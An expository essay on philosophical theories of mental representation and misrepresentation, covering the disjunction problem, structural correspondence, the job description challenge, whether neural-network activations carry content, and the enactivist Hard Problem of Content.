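# How internal states of a physical system could be correct or incorrect about the world

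## Content, vehicles and conditions of correctness

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is a state of a system that stands for something, usually something outside that system. A map is a representation, and so, on the usual view, is the pattern of nerve-cell firing that a rat uses to keep track of its place in a maze. Representations can be right or wrong, which is odd for a physical thing, since a rock, for example, can't be mistaken. Psychologists and neuroscientists routinely explain why an action succeeded by what the agent represented correctly, and why it failed by what the agent got wrong. There is still no agreed account of which physical facts give an internal state something to be right or wrong about.

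In an older car's fuel gauge, a float in the tank changes an electrical resistance as the fuel level changes, and the resulting change in current moves a needle on the dashboard. When the tank is half full, the needle points to the middle of the dial. The needle's position is the *vehicle*, the physical state that carries the representation. Its *content* is that the tank is half full. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses the term "satisfaction condition" for the condition under which a state represents accurately. Here, the condition is that the tank is half full. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state has a content whose satisfaction conditions are not met. If the needle jams in the middle and the driver continues until the tank is empty, the needle's position still has the content that the tank is half full, but that condition is no longer met.

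The needle of a fuel gauge has a weight, a colour and an angle, none of which is true or false. The needle on the temperature dial beside it may sit at the same angle but have a different content, and one may be accurate while the other is not. Accuracy therefore belongs to the content, given the state of the tank or the engine, rather than to the angle. The same is true of a voltage in a circuit or a firing rate in a neuron. Calling 3 volts false is a category mistake because it ascribes to a physical quantity a property that only contents can have.

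It is easy to confuse the properties of a vehicle with the properties of what it represents. Millikan (1991), in *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth*, recalls her small daughter waking in her mother's bed and announcing "I saw your dream!", as if the dream were her mother's because it took place in her mother's bed. Millikan thinks subtler forms of the confusion persist among philosophers who know the danger. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns more generally that the properties of a vehicle need not turn up in what it represents, nor the other way round. For example, a brain state that represents something slow can itself be fast. Similarly, a resemblance between two internal states does not show, without further argument, that the system represents two things in the world as alike.

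Egan's example of an adding machine shows how vehicle and content are related. Two physical states of the machine, p₁ and p₂, cause a third, p₃. The realization function maps these physical states to symbols, so that one voltage pattern counts as the numeral 2 and another as the numeral 3. The interpretation function maps the symbols to numbers. The machine adds if, whenever the input states map to n and m, the state they cause maps to n + m. Only the physical states are causes here, so a technician could predict everything the machine does without knowing that anything in it stands for a number. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, illustrates the problem this raises with his dog Cinnamon, who licks his face because she represents that he is home. If the firing of her neurons fully causes the licking, it's unclear what the content contributes. Piccinini thinks the problem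 can be solved, but anyone who wants content to explain behaviour has to show how.

### Descriptions and directions

Some representations specify how things should be. If a thermostat dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the dial isn't wrong, because the room is what has to change. Philosophers call the dial's content *directive*, and they call the content of a gauge, which represents how things are, *descriptive*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* lists how we evaluate the corresponding mental states: beliefs as true or false, desires as satisfied or not, and motor instructions as correctly or incorrectly executed. The term "satisfaction condition" covers all of these. For a description, it is how things must be for the content to be true or accurate, and for a command or goal, it is what must come about for the content to be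 fulfilled.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, criticizes the philosophical literature for relying on descriptive examples, such as fly detectors and edge detectors, when neuroscientists also ascribe content to motor commands and error signals. Her everyday examples of directives include blueprints and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner. A single state can have both descriptive and directive content. A car's low-fuel light plausibly does, since it means both that the fuel is low and that the driver should fill up.

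### Who decides what the needle means

The fuel gauge's content is easy to explain because engineers chose the marks on the dial and drivers learned to read them. Had the engineers printed "full" at the left end and "empty" at the right, a needle at the far left would mean a full tank. Such content is *derived*, meaning that it comes from the intentions and conventions of people whose own thoughts already have content. Words also have derived content. Piccinini points out that "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish, and the obvious explanation is that the two groups of speakers use it differently.

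That explanation can't account for all content. If the states in a speaker's brain got their content from an interpreter, the interpreter's states would need content too, and a regress would follow. A neuroscientist may read a rat's neural activity much as a driver reads a gauge, but that doesn't explain the activity's content, because the rat was finding its way before she arrived and her reading is itself a thought whose content needs explaining. So at least some states must have *original* content, which needs no interpreter. Most philosophers in this field also require that an explanation of original content not use meaning, aboutness or any similar notion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, it doesn't help to learn that a thought means that Colleen has measles because it is about Colleen's having measles.

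### Why correlation leaves no room for error

Correlation is an obvious physical relation to try. Smoke goes with fire, and the rings in a tree stump go with the tree's age, whether or not anybody interprets them. Philosophers call this *natural meaning*, and its drawback is that it can't be false. If spots mean measles in this sense, then anyone with the spots has measles, whereas a person can say "Colleen currently has measles" when Colleen is well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske defined the relation strictly. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. This definition makes misindication impossible, so the jammed needle doesn't indicate half a tank at all.

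We could relax the definition to require only a cause that usually produces the state. Suppose a state R in some animal usually occurs when the animal sees a horse, but a cow at dusk occasionally triggers it too. We want to say that R means *horse* and that the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse. But cows at dusk are among the causes of R, so why doesn't R mean *horse-or-cow-at-dusk*, in which case the animal has made no mistake? This is the *disjunction problem*, and its best-known version is in a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The problem is most serious for what Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, because anything that triggers the state then counts as part of its content and the state can never be in error.

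Suppose 90 of every 100 occurrences of an internal state R follow a horse and the other 10 follow a cow at dusk. Given R, the probability of a horse is 0.9, and the probability of a horse or a cow at dusk is 1. Because "A or B" is never less probable than A alone, choosing R's content by strength of correlation favours *horse or cow at dusk*, the reading on which the animal is never wrong.

One proposed repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, which seems to exclude the cow. But even in good light, R has several causes. The horse reflects a pattern of light, the light produces an image on the retina, and the image leads to R, so R could equally mean the horse, the light pattern or the image. (The fuel gauge has a similar chain, from fuel to float to current, and only its makers' intention makes it represent the fuel.) Fodor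 also asked why R shouldn't mean *horse-in-good-light*, and why, even if R means *horse* in good light, it should still mean *horse* at dusk, as it must if the animal is to be wrong about the cow.

Dretske once proposed that a learning period in which only horses cause R fixes R's content. But if a cow at dusk would also have caused R during that period, then the animal was learning to respond to horses-or-cows-at-dusk. Fodor proposed that cows cause R only because horses do. If horses did not cause R, cows would not either, but horses would still cause R if cows did not. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can state such conditions without implicitly assuming that R means *horse*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no commonly agreed solution.

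*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal vision to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At least at first, the wearer reaches left for things that are on the right, and it's natural to say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where they are. But the wearer's internal states carry exactly as much information about the locations of objects as the other person's do, so we can't tell which of the two is in error by measuring information. The two people differ in how well their internal states fit the reaching that those states guide.

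### The job description challenge

The disjunction problem concerns which content a state has. A further question is why it should have any content at all. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, thought that philosophers had neglected this question and posed it as the *job description challenge*, which is to explain, in causal or computational terms, what a state does in a system that makes it serve as a representation there. He objected that many of the "representations" in neuroscience respond reliably to some stimulus and then influence something else, as any relay does.

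The float valve in a toilet cistern is a relay of this kind. It rises and falls with the water and shuts off the inlet at a certain height. Saying that the valve represents the water level wouldn't help us understand the cistern any better. Ward reports Ramsey's biological example, the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections without having the job of representing them. She adds a counterpart on the directive side, which she calls a trigger. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but in her view it only causes the contraction and doesn't represent the command to contract.

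Most writers agree, in broad terms, that representations stand in for something else. The needle of a fuel gauge stands in for the fuel level because the driver looks at it instead of looking into the tank. Nobody inside the head reads the brain's states in this way, so the challenge is to explain how a state can stand in for something without anyone consulting it. A good answer can't be so loose that it counts every detector and door stop as a representation, or so strict that it leaves the brain with none. Ward cites several philosophers who find Ramsey's verdict that detectors don't represent too hasty. Among them is Robert Rupert, who holds that a detector can be a genuine mental representation when it sits within a cognitive system, though he agrees that correlation alone isn't enough.

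Ramsey traces his doubts to the 1980s, when he was a graduate student in San Diego and researchers around him were building early neural networks. He kept asking how exactly the units in these models functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply, "What else could they be doing?"

### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. In the basic design, a layer turns its input x into h = f(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b is a list of stored offsets and f is the non-linear function. The list h is the layer's *activation vector*, and it becomes the input of the next layer.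 The last layer produces the output, such as a label for the picture or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program compares the output with a target and computes a number called the *loss*, which is larger when the output is worse. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After many such steps, developers normally freeze the weights, so each new input to the finished network produces new activation vectors but does not change the weights.

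Machine-learning researchers routinely call these activation vectors representations. In the loosest version of this usage, described by Baker and colleagues, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of the data. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the word as an engineering term, useful for saying, for example, that the early layers of an image classifier may respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects. They object to moving from this usage to claims about what a model represents in the philosopher's sense, because the disjunction problem applies to an activation vector just as it does to a neuron. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws a similar distinction, on which a network's weights and activations can encode statistical regularities in data without any state playing a role that depends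 on what the state is about.

The network's outputs can easily have derived content. If engineers label one output "horse", that output means *horse* in the way a fuel gauge's needle means half a tank, and it is wrong when the picture shows a cow. But nobody labeled the layers between input and output. If their activation vectors have content, either someone studying the network assigned it, or it is original and some physical fact about the network must supply it.

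There are several views about what gives an internal state conditions of correctness, in brains and networks alike. On vehicle-based accounts, content depends on the structure of the vehicles, and above all on *structural correspondence*, a mapping under which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent. Philosophers who raise what they call the Hard Problem of Content deny that this or any other physical relation is enough. On accounts based on evaluated control, internal differences have content if they change what a system is ready to do and the system itself checks whether they guided its behaviour properly. On teleosemantic accounts, what a state represents depends on the function for which natural selection or learning has kept it.

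## The view that content comes from a match in structure

On a road map drawn at 1 centimetre to 10 kilometres, the dots for Swansea and Cardiff are 6.5 centimetres apart, so a driver can work out that the cities are 65 kilometres apart. The cartographer could choose the colour of the motorways and the size of the dots, but the spacing of the dots had to keep the proportions of the ground for the map to be useful. Vehicle-based accounts apply the same idea to internal states. A pattern of neural firing, for example, might represent a landscape because relations among the firing cells mirror relations among the places in it. Philosophers call states that represent in this way *structural representations*.

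A map can work in this way without anyone reading it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses a driverless car that the philosopher Robert Cummins described in 1996. As the car rolls forward, cog wheels on its rear axle pull a card through it. A pin running in a slit in the card steers the wheels right where the slit is right of centre and left where it is left of centre. If the car begins at the start of a track whose bends match the slit, it reaches the end without hitting the sides, but it crashes on a track with different bends. The card stands in for bends that the car cannot detect, and we can explain how it does so using only the cogs, the pin and the match between the shapes of the slit and the track.

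In 2004 the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie developed this idea into a theory of content. They say one system structurally resembles another when the physical relations among its parts preserve some of the organization of the other's parts. Part of the theory's appeal is that structure belongs to the vehicle itself, so it can have effects. A downstream neuron can't respond to the fact that a cell's firing correlates with horses, but it can respond to a difference between two firing rates. O'Brien later gave the example of the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip's curvature varies with the temperature, so an engineer only has to connect the curvature to the furnace switch. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) use the same example to argue against him in *Structural and indicator representations*.

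Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that the match itself causes success. They use a test from the philosopher James Woodward, on which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, changing X and nothing else would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between an internal structure and what it represents, and Y is the degree of success of the system that uses it. Their example is an imagined experiment on a rat, whose brain seems to hold a map of its surroundings. If an experimenter distorted the map slightly, the rat should find food slightly less often, and a larger distortion should reduce its success further. Accuracy therefore comes in degrees, and greater accuracy brings more success up to a point. A map as detailed as the world would take too many resources to build and use, and a statistical model that fits past experience too closely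 predicts new cases badly.

An experimenter can't change the similarity between a map and a maze without changing one or the other, so one could object that the map alone deserves the credit for success. Cummins's car helps answer this objection. There are two tracks, A and B, and a card cut for each. Card A gets the car through track A but fails on track B, and card B does the reverse. Knowing which card is in the car lets us predict how the wheels will turn, but to predict whether the car will get through in all four cases, we need to know whether the card matches the track. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski similarly reply that the structure of the vehicle (here, the card) explains what a system does, but success also depends on the surroundings. That seems right, although it assumes we already know which track to compare the card with.

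### Why a match in structure is cheap

Shea defines *structural correspondence* formally. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On the road map, V could be "less than 5 centimetres apart" and H "less than 50 kilometres apart". The function f takes each dot to its town, and two dots are related by V exactly when their towns are related by H. V and H can be different kinds of relation. A weather map uses colour for temperature, and a brain might use the delay between two cells' firing for the distance between two places. If f pairs vehicles and things one to one, the correspondence is an *isomorphism*. Shea allows the looser *homomorphism*, in which f may take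 two vehicles to the same thing.

Suppose four neurons, v₁ to v₄, fire at 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second. The relation "fires more slowly than" holds of six ordered pairs: (v₁, v₂), (v₁, v₃), (v₁, v₄), (v₂, v₃), (v₂, v₄) and (v₃, v₄). The neurons can be assigned one to one to any four things, such as a teapot, the planet Mars, the Eiffel Tower and last year's tax return, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Suppose we assign them in that order, and define H as the relation that holds only of (teapot, Mars), (teapot, tower), (teapot, tax return), (Mars, tower), (Mars, tax return) and (tower, tax return). The neurons then correspond perfectly to the four things, because one neuron fires more slowly than another exactly when H holds of the things assigned to them. Each of the other 23 assignments also gives a perfect correspondence, with its own H.

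Nothing in the definition excludes H, even though it looks like a cheat. In the mathematical sense, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations on them. For any of these relations and any of the 24 assignments, we can define a matching relation on the neurons. The mathematician Max Newman made this kind of objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. If we claim only that some relation or other has a certain structure, we claim almost nothing beyond how many things there are.

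This is a serious problem for a theory of content because it removes the possibility of error. Suppose the four neurons are supposed to rank four monkeys by dominance, but they rank the middle two in the wrong order. We want to say that the animal with these neurons has made a mistake. But its neurons correspond perfectly to the monkeys under some other relation, and they also correspond to the true dominance order if we assign neurons to monkeys differently. If a state represents whatever it corresponds to, we can always find a reading on which it is correct. There are thousands of these unwanted readings, whereas the disjunction problem involved only one, *horse or cow at dusk*.

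Allowing only natural relations, such as *heavier than*, wouldn't rule out enough matches. Any four objects of different weights match the order of the neurons' firing rates under one of the 24 assignments, and the same objects will usually differ in age and size too. Shea also thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides would exclude too much, and that any restriction needs a principled reason.

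A match is much less likely if something fixes the assignment and the worldly relation in advance. Suppose v₁ goes with the teapot, v₂ with the kettle and so on, and the relation has to be weight. Only one of the 24 possible orders of firing rate will then match, and with ten neurons only one in 3,628,800 will. Matches were easy to find because we were free to choose what goes with what, so a theory of content needs some fact about the system that removes that choice.

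### Exploited correspondence

Most defenders of structural representation look for that fact in how the system uses the correspondence. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under certain mappings, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The British still carried out the Survey of India because they wanted a relation that officials could readily respond to (distance on paper) to match one that mattered to them (distance on the ground).

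Shea's definition includes both requirements. A correspondence between V and H is *exploitable* by a system if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and H and the things it relates are significant to the system, given what it has to do.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells an example from Shea's earlier work that fails the sensitivity requirement. Suppose that a woman's neurons differ slightly in hue, and that under some mapping their hues happen to mirror the relative heights of the trees on her street. No process in her brain takes a difference in hue as an input. Repainting all her neurons would change nothing she thinks or does, so the hues don't represent the trees. Williams also describes a case that fails the significance requirement. Distances between patterns of activity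 in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's processing may well be sensitive to those patterns, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether it catches flies.

The processing has to respond to V systematically. If V is a delay between two cells' firing, the processing has to treat delays of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds in a suitably graded way, and treat the same delay alike whichever cells produce it. V also has to exist independently of how the system uses it. The psychologist Randy Gallistel counts some correspondences that exist only through an interpretive code, such as the one between masses and written numerals. Shea finds this too liberal, because a device that merely looked up a separate reaction for each symbol would qualify. We could define a relation on the symbols from the reactions they produce, which would again allow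 arbitrary relations.

An exploitable correspondence becomes an *exploited* one, and gives rise to content, when it directly explains how the system performs its task functions. These are, roughly, outcomes that the system produces robustly and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Requiring a direct explanation excludes correspondences that merely accompany the one that explains the system's success. For example, water mains often run beneath roads, so a street map also corresponds to the pipes, but drivers reach their destinations because the map matches the roads.

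When a correspondence meets these conditions, two vehicles that stand in V represent that the corresponding things stand in H. Such a representation can still be mistaken, because the match has to hold only approximately, and only on the occasions that explain the system's success. Suppose a certain delay between two cells has served an animal well because it matched a gap of about 1 centimetre between two objects. If somebody then moves the objects 3 centimetres apart, the same delay still represents a gap of 1 centimetre, so it is wrong.

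Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give three simpler conditions, which Williams takes to summarise a broad agreement among defenders of the view. First, the system performs some task. Second, the outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task. Third, success depends on how close that resemblance is. Lee and Calder explain error by distinguishing a representation's *target*, roughly the thing the system is using it to deal with, from its *content*, roughly how things would have to be for the system to succeed. For example, a rat in a new maze may rely on the map it formed in an old one. The map's target is the new maze and its content is the layout of the old one, so the map is accurate to the extent that the new maze has that layout.

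### How much the vehicle still contributes

Once use is part of the account, the account may no longer be vehicle-based. If we reverse the steering linkage in Cummins's car, so that a slit to the right of centre turns the wheels left, the car gets through the mirror image of the old track and crashes on the original. If the card represents a track, it now represents a different one, though only the machinery around it has changed. Nirshberg and Shapiro make a similar point with the thermostat's strip, which won't keep a room at an even temperature if somebody installs it in a washing machine. O'Brien and Opie hoped that the intrinsic properties of vehicles would mostly determine their content, and Nirshberg and Shapiro think the appeal to use gives up what was supposed to make O'Brien and Opie's theory distinctive.

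Structure can supply contents that nothing else about the system supplies. An unlabelled dot on a map represents a particular place because of its position among the other dots. Shea argues that the same could happen in the brain. A new cell might join a rat's map of its surroundings without ever having responded to a location, and it would still represent one because of its connections to the other cells. A theory that based content only on what each cell responds to would give the new cell no content.

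However, structure alone doesn't settle what a state is about, and few defenders of structural representation claim that it does. Cummins is an exception, since he accepted that a structure represents everything that shares its form. This is a serious problem, because it leaves no particular thing for the structure to be wrong about. Others combine structural correspondence with another theory, in what Lee and Calder call a hybrid account. On such an account, structural correspondence explains why a component counts as a representation at all, which answers Ramsey's job description challenge, and the other theory, such as one that appeals to natural selection, explains what the component is about. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, lists a theory of content as only one of several reasons for interest in structural representations.

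### Structural representations and detectors

Several philosophers have argued that structural representations are really detectors. If so, Ramsey's objection that detectors are only relays applies to them too. The thermostat seems to support this view, because its strip is a standard example of a detector and the strip's possible curvatures mirror the order of possible temperatures.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the mirroring makes no difference to how a thermostat works. They imagine a strip whose shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The shapes no longer mirror the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat still works as long as each temperature produces its own shape and each shape puts the furnace in the right state. A map scrambled in the same way would be useless. They also distinguish systems by what controls their behaviour. A commuter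 who knows the way responds to each landmark as it appears, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, whereas a stranger following satellite navigation depends on what is going on inside the device. Because the internal structure guides behaviour, a system can also use it offline, for example to plan a trip for next week or to consider a route it will never take.

Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that the difference between structural correspondence and detection is only one of degree. They describe a spring scale whose spring stretches in steps of 1 centimetre, one for each full gram. A longer spring still means a heavier load, so the scale structurally corresponds to weight, if coarsely. We can replace the spring with one that moves only at every second gram, then one that moves at every fourth, and continue until the spring has a single step, at 100 kilograms. That last spring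 is a switch that detects whether a load weighs at least 100 kilograms, and it is hard to name a point in the series where structural correspondence stopped.

They also deny that only structural representations explain success. Suppose a cell in a frog's visual system fires when a fly passes and makes the frog snap its tongue. If we keep the cell firing but break its connection with flies, the frog will still snap but go hungry. The correspondence between the cell and flies therefore explains the frog's success in the same way the match between map and maze explains the rat's.

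Nirshberg and Shapiro suggest that the scrambled strip may still mirror temperature to anyone with the right key. They compare it to a grid of cells in which the active ones form a square. If we moved all the cells into a single row, they could still depict the square, provided the processes that use them went on treating the same cells as neighbours. Those processes use a relation among the cells, wherever the cells lie, and the comparison works only if the thermostat uses its strip in a similar way. But the imagined thermostat has a separate reaction to each shape, which makes it a look-up device of the kind Shea excludes, so the scrambled strip still supports Gładziejewski and Miłkowski.

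The example of the springs is harder to answer, but it may prove less than it seems to. A device with two states can be ordered in only two ways, so its order has an even chance of matching the order of the things it detects. With ten states, luck is a poor explanation for a match. Structure therefore explains less as the number of states falls, and it explains almost nothing in the case of the switch. We can accept that there is no sharp line and still think a map with hundreds of related parts differs greatly from an oil light.

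Shea gives vervet monkeys' alarm calls as an example of content that doesn't rely on structure. The monkeys have one call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation on the calls that mirrors *higher than*, but the monkeys don't use it. A vervet that hears the leopard call responds without comparing it with the other calls. Its response helps it survive because the call correlates with leopards. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that the three calls together are not a structural representation, though they count each single call as a very coarse one. Either way, a monkey can give the leopard call when there is no leopard, so a system can be wrong even if it doesn't use any relation between its states.

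In 2021, the philosopher Marco Facchin used the overlap to argue against structural representations. As Lee and Calder report his argument, philosophers commonly set four conditions for a structural representation: it must correspond in structure to what it represents, guide action, be usable offline, and allow the system to detect its own errors. Facchin argues that every detector meets the first two, because the order of its states in time mirrors the order of the events it detects, and any system that relies on the detector is at least sensitive to that order. Some more elaborate detectors meet all four. Since detectors fail the job description challenge, he concludes that structural representations fail it too.

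Lee and Calder offer three replies. Defenders could look for a fifth condition that maps meet and detectors don't, but nobody has proposed a plausible one. They could say that the four conditions come in degrees, and that a map used to plan routes meets them far more fully than any detector. Or they could accept that the elaborate detectors are representations.

The last two replies complement each other. If Facchin's argument is sound, either maps and certain detectors both count as representations or neither does, and we need a separate reason to think that neither does. The usual reason is that if detectors count, so do far too many other things, including a gun's firing pin, which varies reliably with the position of the trigger. But a firing pin can't be used offline and doesn't detect errors, so we can count Facchin's detectors as representations without counting the firing pin. Maley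 would draw the boundary differently, arguing in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are just analog representations, which puts the rat's map in the same category as liquid thermometers and analog clocks.

### Similarity without correlation

All the examples so far involve a causal link or correlation as well as a match, so a sceptic might suspect that the correlation is what explains the content. Shea thinks a match can exist without a correlation, at least in principle. He borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls across sand and by chance traces a likeness of Winston Churchill. The figure carries no correlational information about Churchill, since it would have been the same had he looked different. Somebody who noticed the likeness could still use it to compare the distance between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose.

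*Correspondence Theory of Semantic Information* (Miłkowski, 2020) bases a general theory on similarity of this kind. *Semantic information* can be true or accurate, unlike information in the communications engineer's sense, which concerns only how probable a message is. Earlier theories explained semantic information by correlation, causation, natural laws or logical inference, none of which Miłkowski uses. Miłkowski's short summary of the theory, *Correspondence Is Information*, gives the example of two translations of the *Iliad*. A reader of the English one can work out much of what the Polish one contains, because the two are similar.

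The theory starts from the ways in which a physical vehicle can vary, and sorts particular items, or *tokens*, into *types*. For example, patches of paint on a canvas and parts of a building might both count as tokens of *arched window* or *flat roof*. The logicians Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman defined a strict mapping between two such classifications, called an *infomorphism*, in which a token in one belongs to a type exactly when its counterpart in the other belongs to the corresponding type. Because real likenesses are rarely so exact, Miłkowski lets tokens belong to types to a degree, and requires only some of the tokens and types to correspond. He calls the result *infocorrespondence*, and on his account it determines whether a piece of information is accurate.

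Relaxing the definition makes correspondences even more common, which Miłkowski welcomes. A picture can carry an open message and a hidden one, such as a spy's face worked into a landscape, and he sees no need to decide in advance which it carries. He argues that grounding the classifications fixes the correspondence and so removes the triviality. Semantic information in his sense needs no producer or user, but it must be used before it functions as a representation for anybody.

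A person can decide to sort patches of paint by the shape of the windows they depict, but nobody makes that decision for a neuron, so the difficulty is finding some other fact that determines the classification. Similarity also doesn't determine which of two similar things is supposed to match the other. Miłkowski mentions Canaletto's painting of Castle Square in Warsaw, which was so detailed that builders could use it to reconstruct the square after it was completely destroyed. The painting resembles both the square Canaletto saw and the one the builders put up. If a window in the painting differs from the original window, Canaletto made a mistake, and if it differs from the rebuilt one, the builders did. The degree of similarity could be the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine who made the mistake.

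## Doubts that physical relations ever yield content

Canaletto's painting resembles two squares, and the resemblance doesn't determine which one it has to match. Some philosophers think every physical relation has this shortcoming. We can measure how closely two things resemble each other, or how often they occur together, but no such measurement seems to show that one of them is *wrong* about the other. Some of these philosophers conclude that minds without language have no content. Others treat content as a convenient way for scientists to describe what they have explained in other terms, or place it in public language rather than inside the head.

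### The Hard Problem of Content

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, draw the most sweeping conclusion. They defend a radical form of *enactivism*, the view that cognition consists in an organism's interactions with its surroundings. Their main argument, the *Hard Problem of Content*, comes from their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A naturalistic explanation of content may use only ingredients that the sciences already accept and that don't presuppose content.
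2. The only kind of information that passes this test is covariance. One state carries information about another, in this sense, if the two occur together lawfully or reliably enough.
3. Content has satisfaction conditions, and covariance doesn't supply any.
4. Basic minds, meaning those without language, have no other source of content.
5. So basic minds have no content.

Premise 3 repeats the objection to natural meaning that a correlation can break down but can't be false. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin extend the argument to structural correspondence, which they think is just as common in nature and just as lacking in standards. Biological function is more promising, since a heart that beats irregularly is failing at something. But they argue that it still isn't enough, because we can fully explain an animal's interactions with the world without mentioning content, and because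 biological functions set standards for activity, not for truth.

Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet. Natural selection favoured snapping because it caught flies, so the frog's response has failed. But we can explain the snap by the frog's sensitivity to small dark moving things and the history that made this sensitivity useful. The explanation doesn't seem to need a state with the content that a fly is there. Failure also isn't the same as falsehood, since an irregular heartbeat is a failure but doesn't misrepresent anything.

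If nobody has explained how a frog's states get content, it follows only that their content is unexplained. To conclude that the states have no content, Hutto and Myin also need premise 4, the claim that we can explain what frogs do without appealing to content. That claim is partly empirical, and it has to hold for a great many animals.

### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin think that a frog's responses target flies, and they call this kind of targeting *Ur-intentionality*. It is a way of being directed at something without representing that thing as being any particular way, so it has no satisfaction conditions.

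Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, doubts that interaction alone can be directed at anything in the relevant sense. You can wrestle with the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, without knowing who he is. Matthen asks how cognition differs from wrestling if both are just interaction. He also notes that animals store what they learn. If a dog has learned to expect food at five o'clock and none arrives, it will sit by its bowl, bother its owner, whine and slobber. A single learned association controls all this behaviour, and there is no food for the dog to interact with. It's natural to say that the dog expected food and was wrong. Hutto and Myin can accept that learning has changed the dog, but they need to explain its behaviour without saying that it had a mistaken expectation.

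They accept that people have true and false beliefs. On their view, content arises when people master certain social practices, especially linguistic ones, in which they hold themselves to standards beyond their own inclinations. A child may be inclined to call a fox a dog, but she would be wrong because her community doesn't use the word that way.

Explaining content by social practices would be circular if only a mind that already had content could take part in them. Hutto and Myin set out the worry as three claims: social practices require cognition, cognition requires intentionality (directedness at things), and intentionality requires content. They reject the third claim because they think the most basic kind of intentionality, which they call Ur-intentionality, is directedness without content.

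Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, accepts Ur-intentionality but thinks this picture leaves out a large middle ground. Cognitive scientists ascribe content to cells that detect edges, to the maps in rats' brains and to the intermediate stages of understanding a sentence. These states aren't beliefs or desires, and it is hard to see how social practice could give them content, especially in animals that have no social practices. Coelho Mollo concedes that his objection loses its force if we reject representational explanations in cognitive science, which leaves the question of whether those explanations need content.

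### Whether covariance was ever the whole story

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that philosophers solved the problem decades ago. He agrees that covariance isn't content, partly because covariance is symmetrical. A tree's age covaries with its rings just as the rings covary with its age, but nobody would say the age represents the rings. More generally, a relation holds only between things that exist, whereas a person who hallucinates represents something that isn't there. If content were simply a relation between a vehicle and its target, false content would be impossible.

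According to Miłkowski, almost no one in the field has held that covariance alone constitutes content. Dretske, for example, combined indication with function. In his definition, d's being G means that w is F when two conditions hold:

- d has the function of indicating the condition of w;
- d performs this function partly by indicating, through being G, that w is F.

Suppose that part of someone's visual pathway has the function of indicating what is in the scene in front of her, and that a certain pattern of firing is how it would indicate a human figure if it were working properly. If damage to her sight produces that firing when nobody is there, the firing indicates nothing, because indication can't be false. But the pathway still has its function, so the firing still has the content that there is a human figure, and that content is false.

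Hutto and Myin could reply that a function sets a standard only for doing a job. But in Dretske's definition, the job is to indicate *that w is F*, so failing at it in this way amounts to being false. To avoid this conclusion, they have to deny that natural selection ever gives a state that kind of job, rather than one like helping to catch flies. Miłkowski criticizes Dretske's account for, among other things, failing to connect content with the control of action, and his own account relies on control that the system evaluates.

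Matthen also accepts premise 3 but thinks Hutto and Myin draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose Sally believes p and believes that if p then q. We expect her to be disposed to believe q. But if all we know is that one of her states covaries with p and another with the conditional, we have no reason to expect this. Hutto and Myin infer that a theory of content needs a richer kind of information than covariance. Matthen replies that the theory needs a suitably organised system, one that processes its states in ways that fit the logic of the information they carry. In vision, for example, cells might respond separately to circles, lines and an oval, while cells at a later stage respond only when these shapes form a face.

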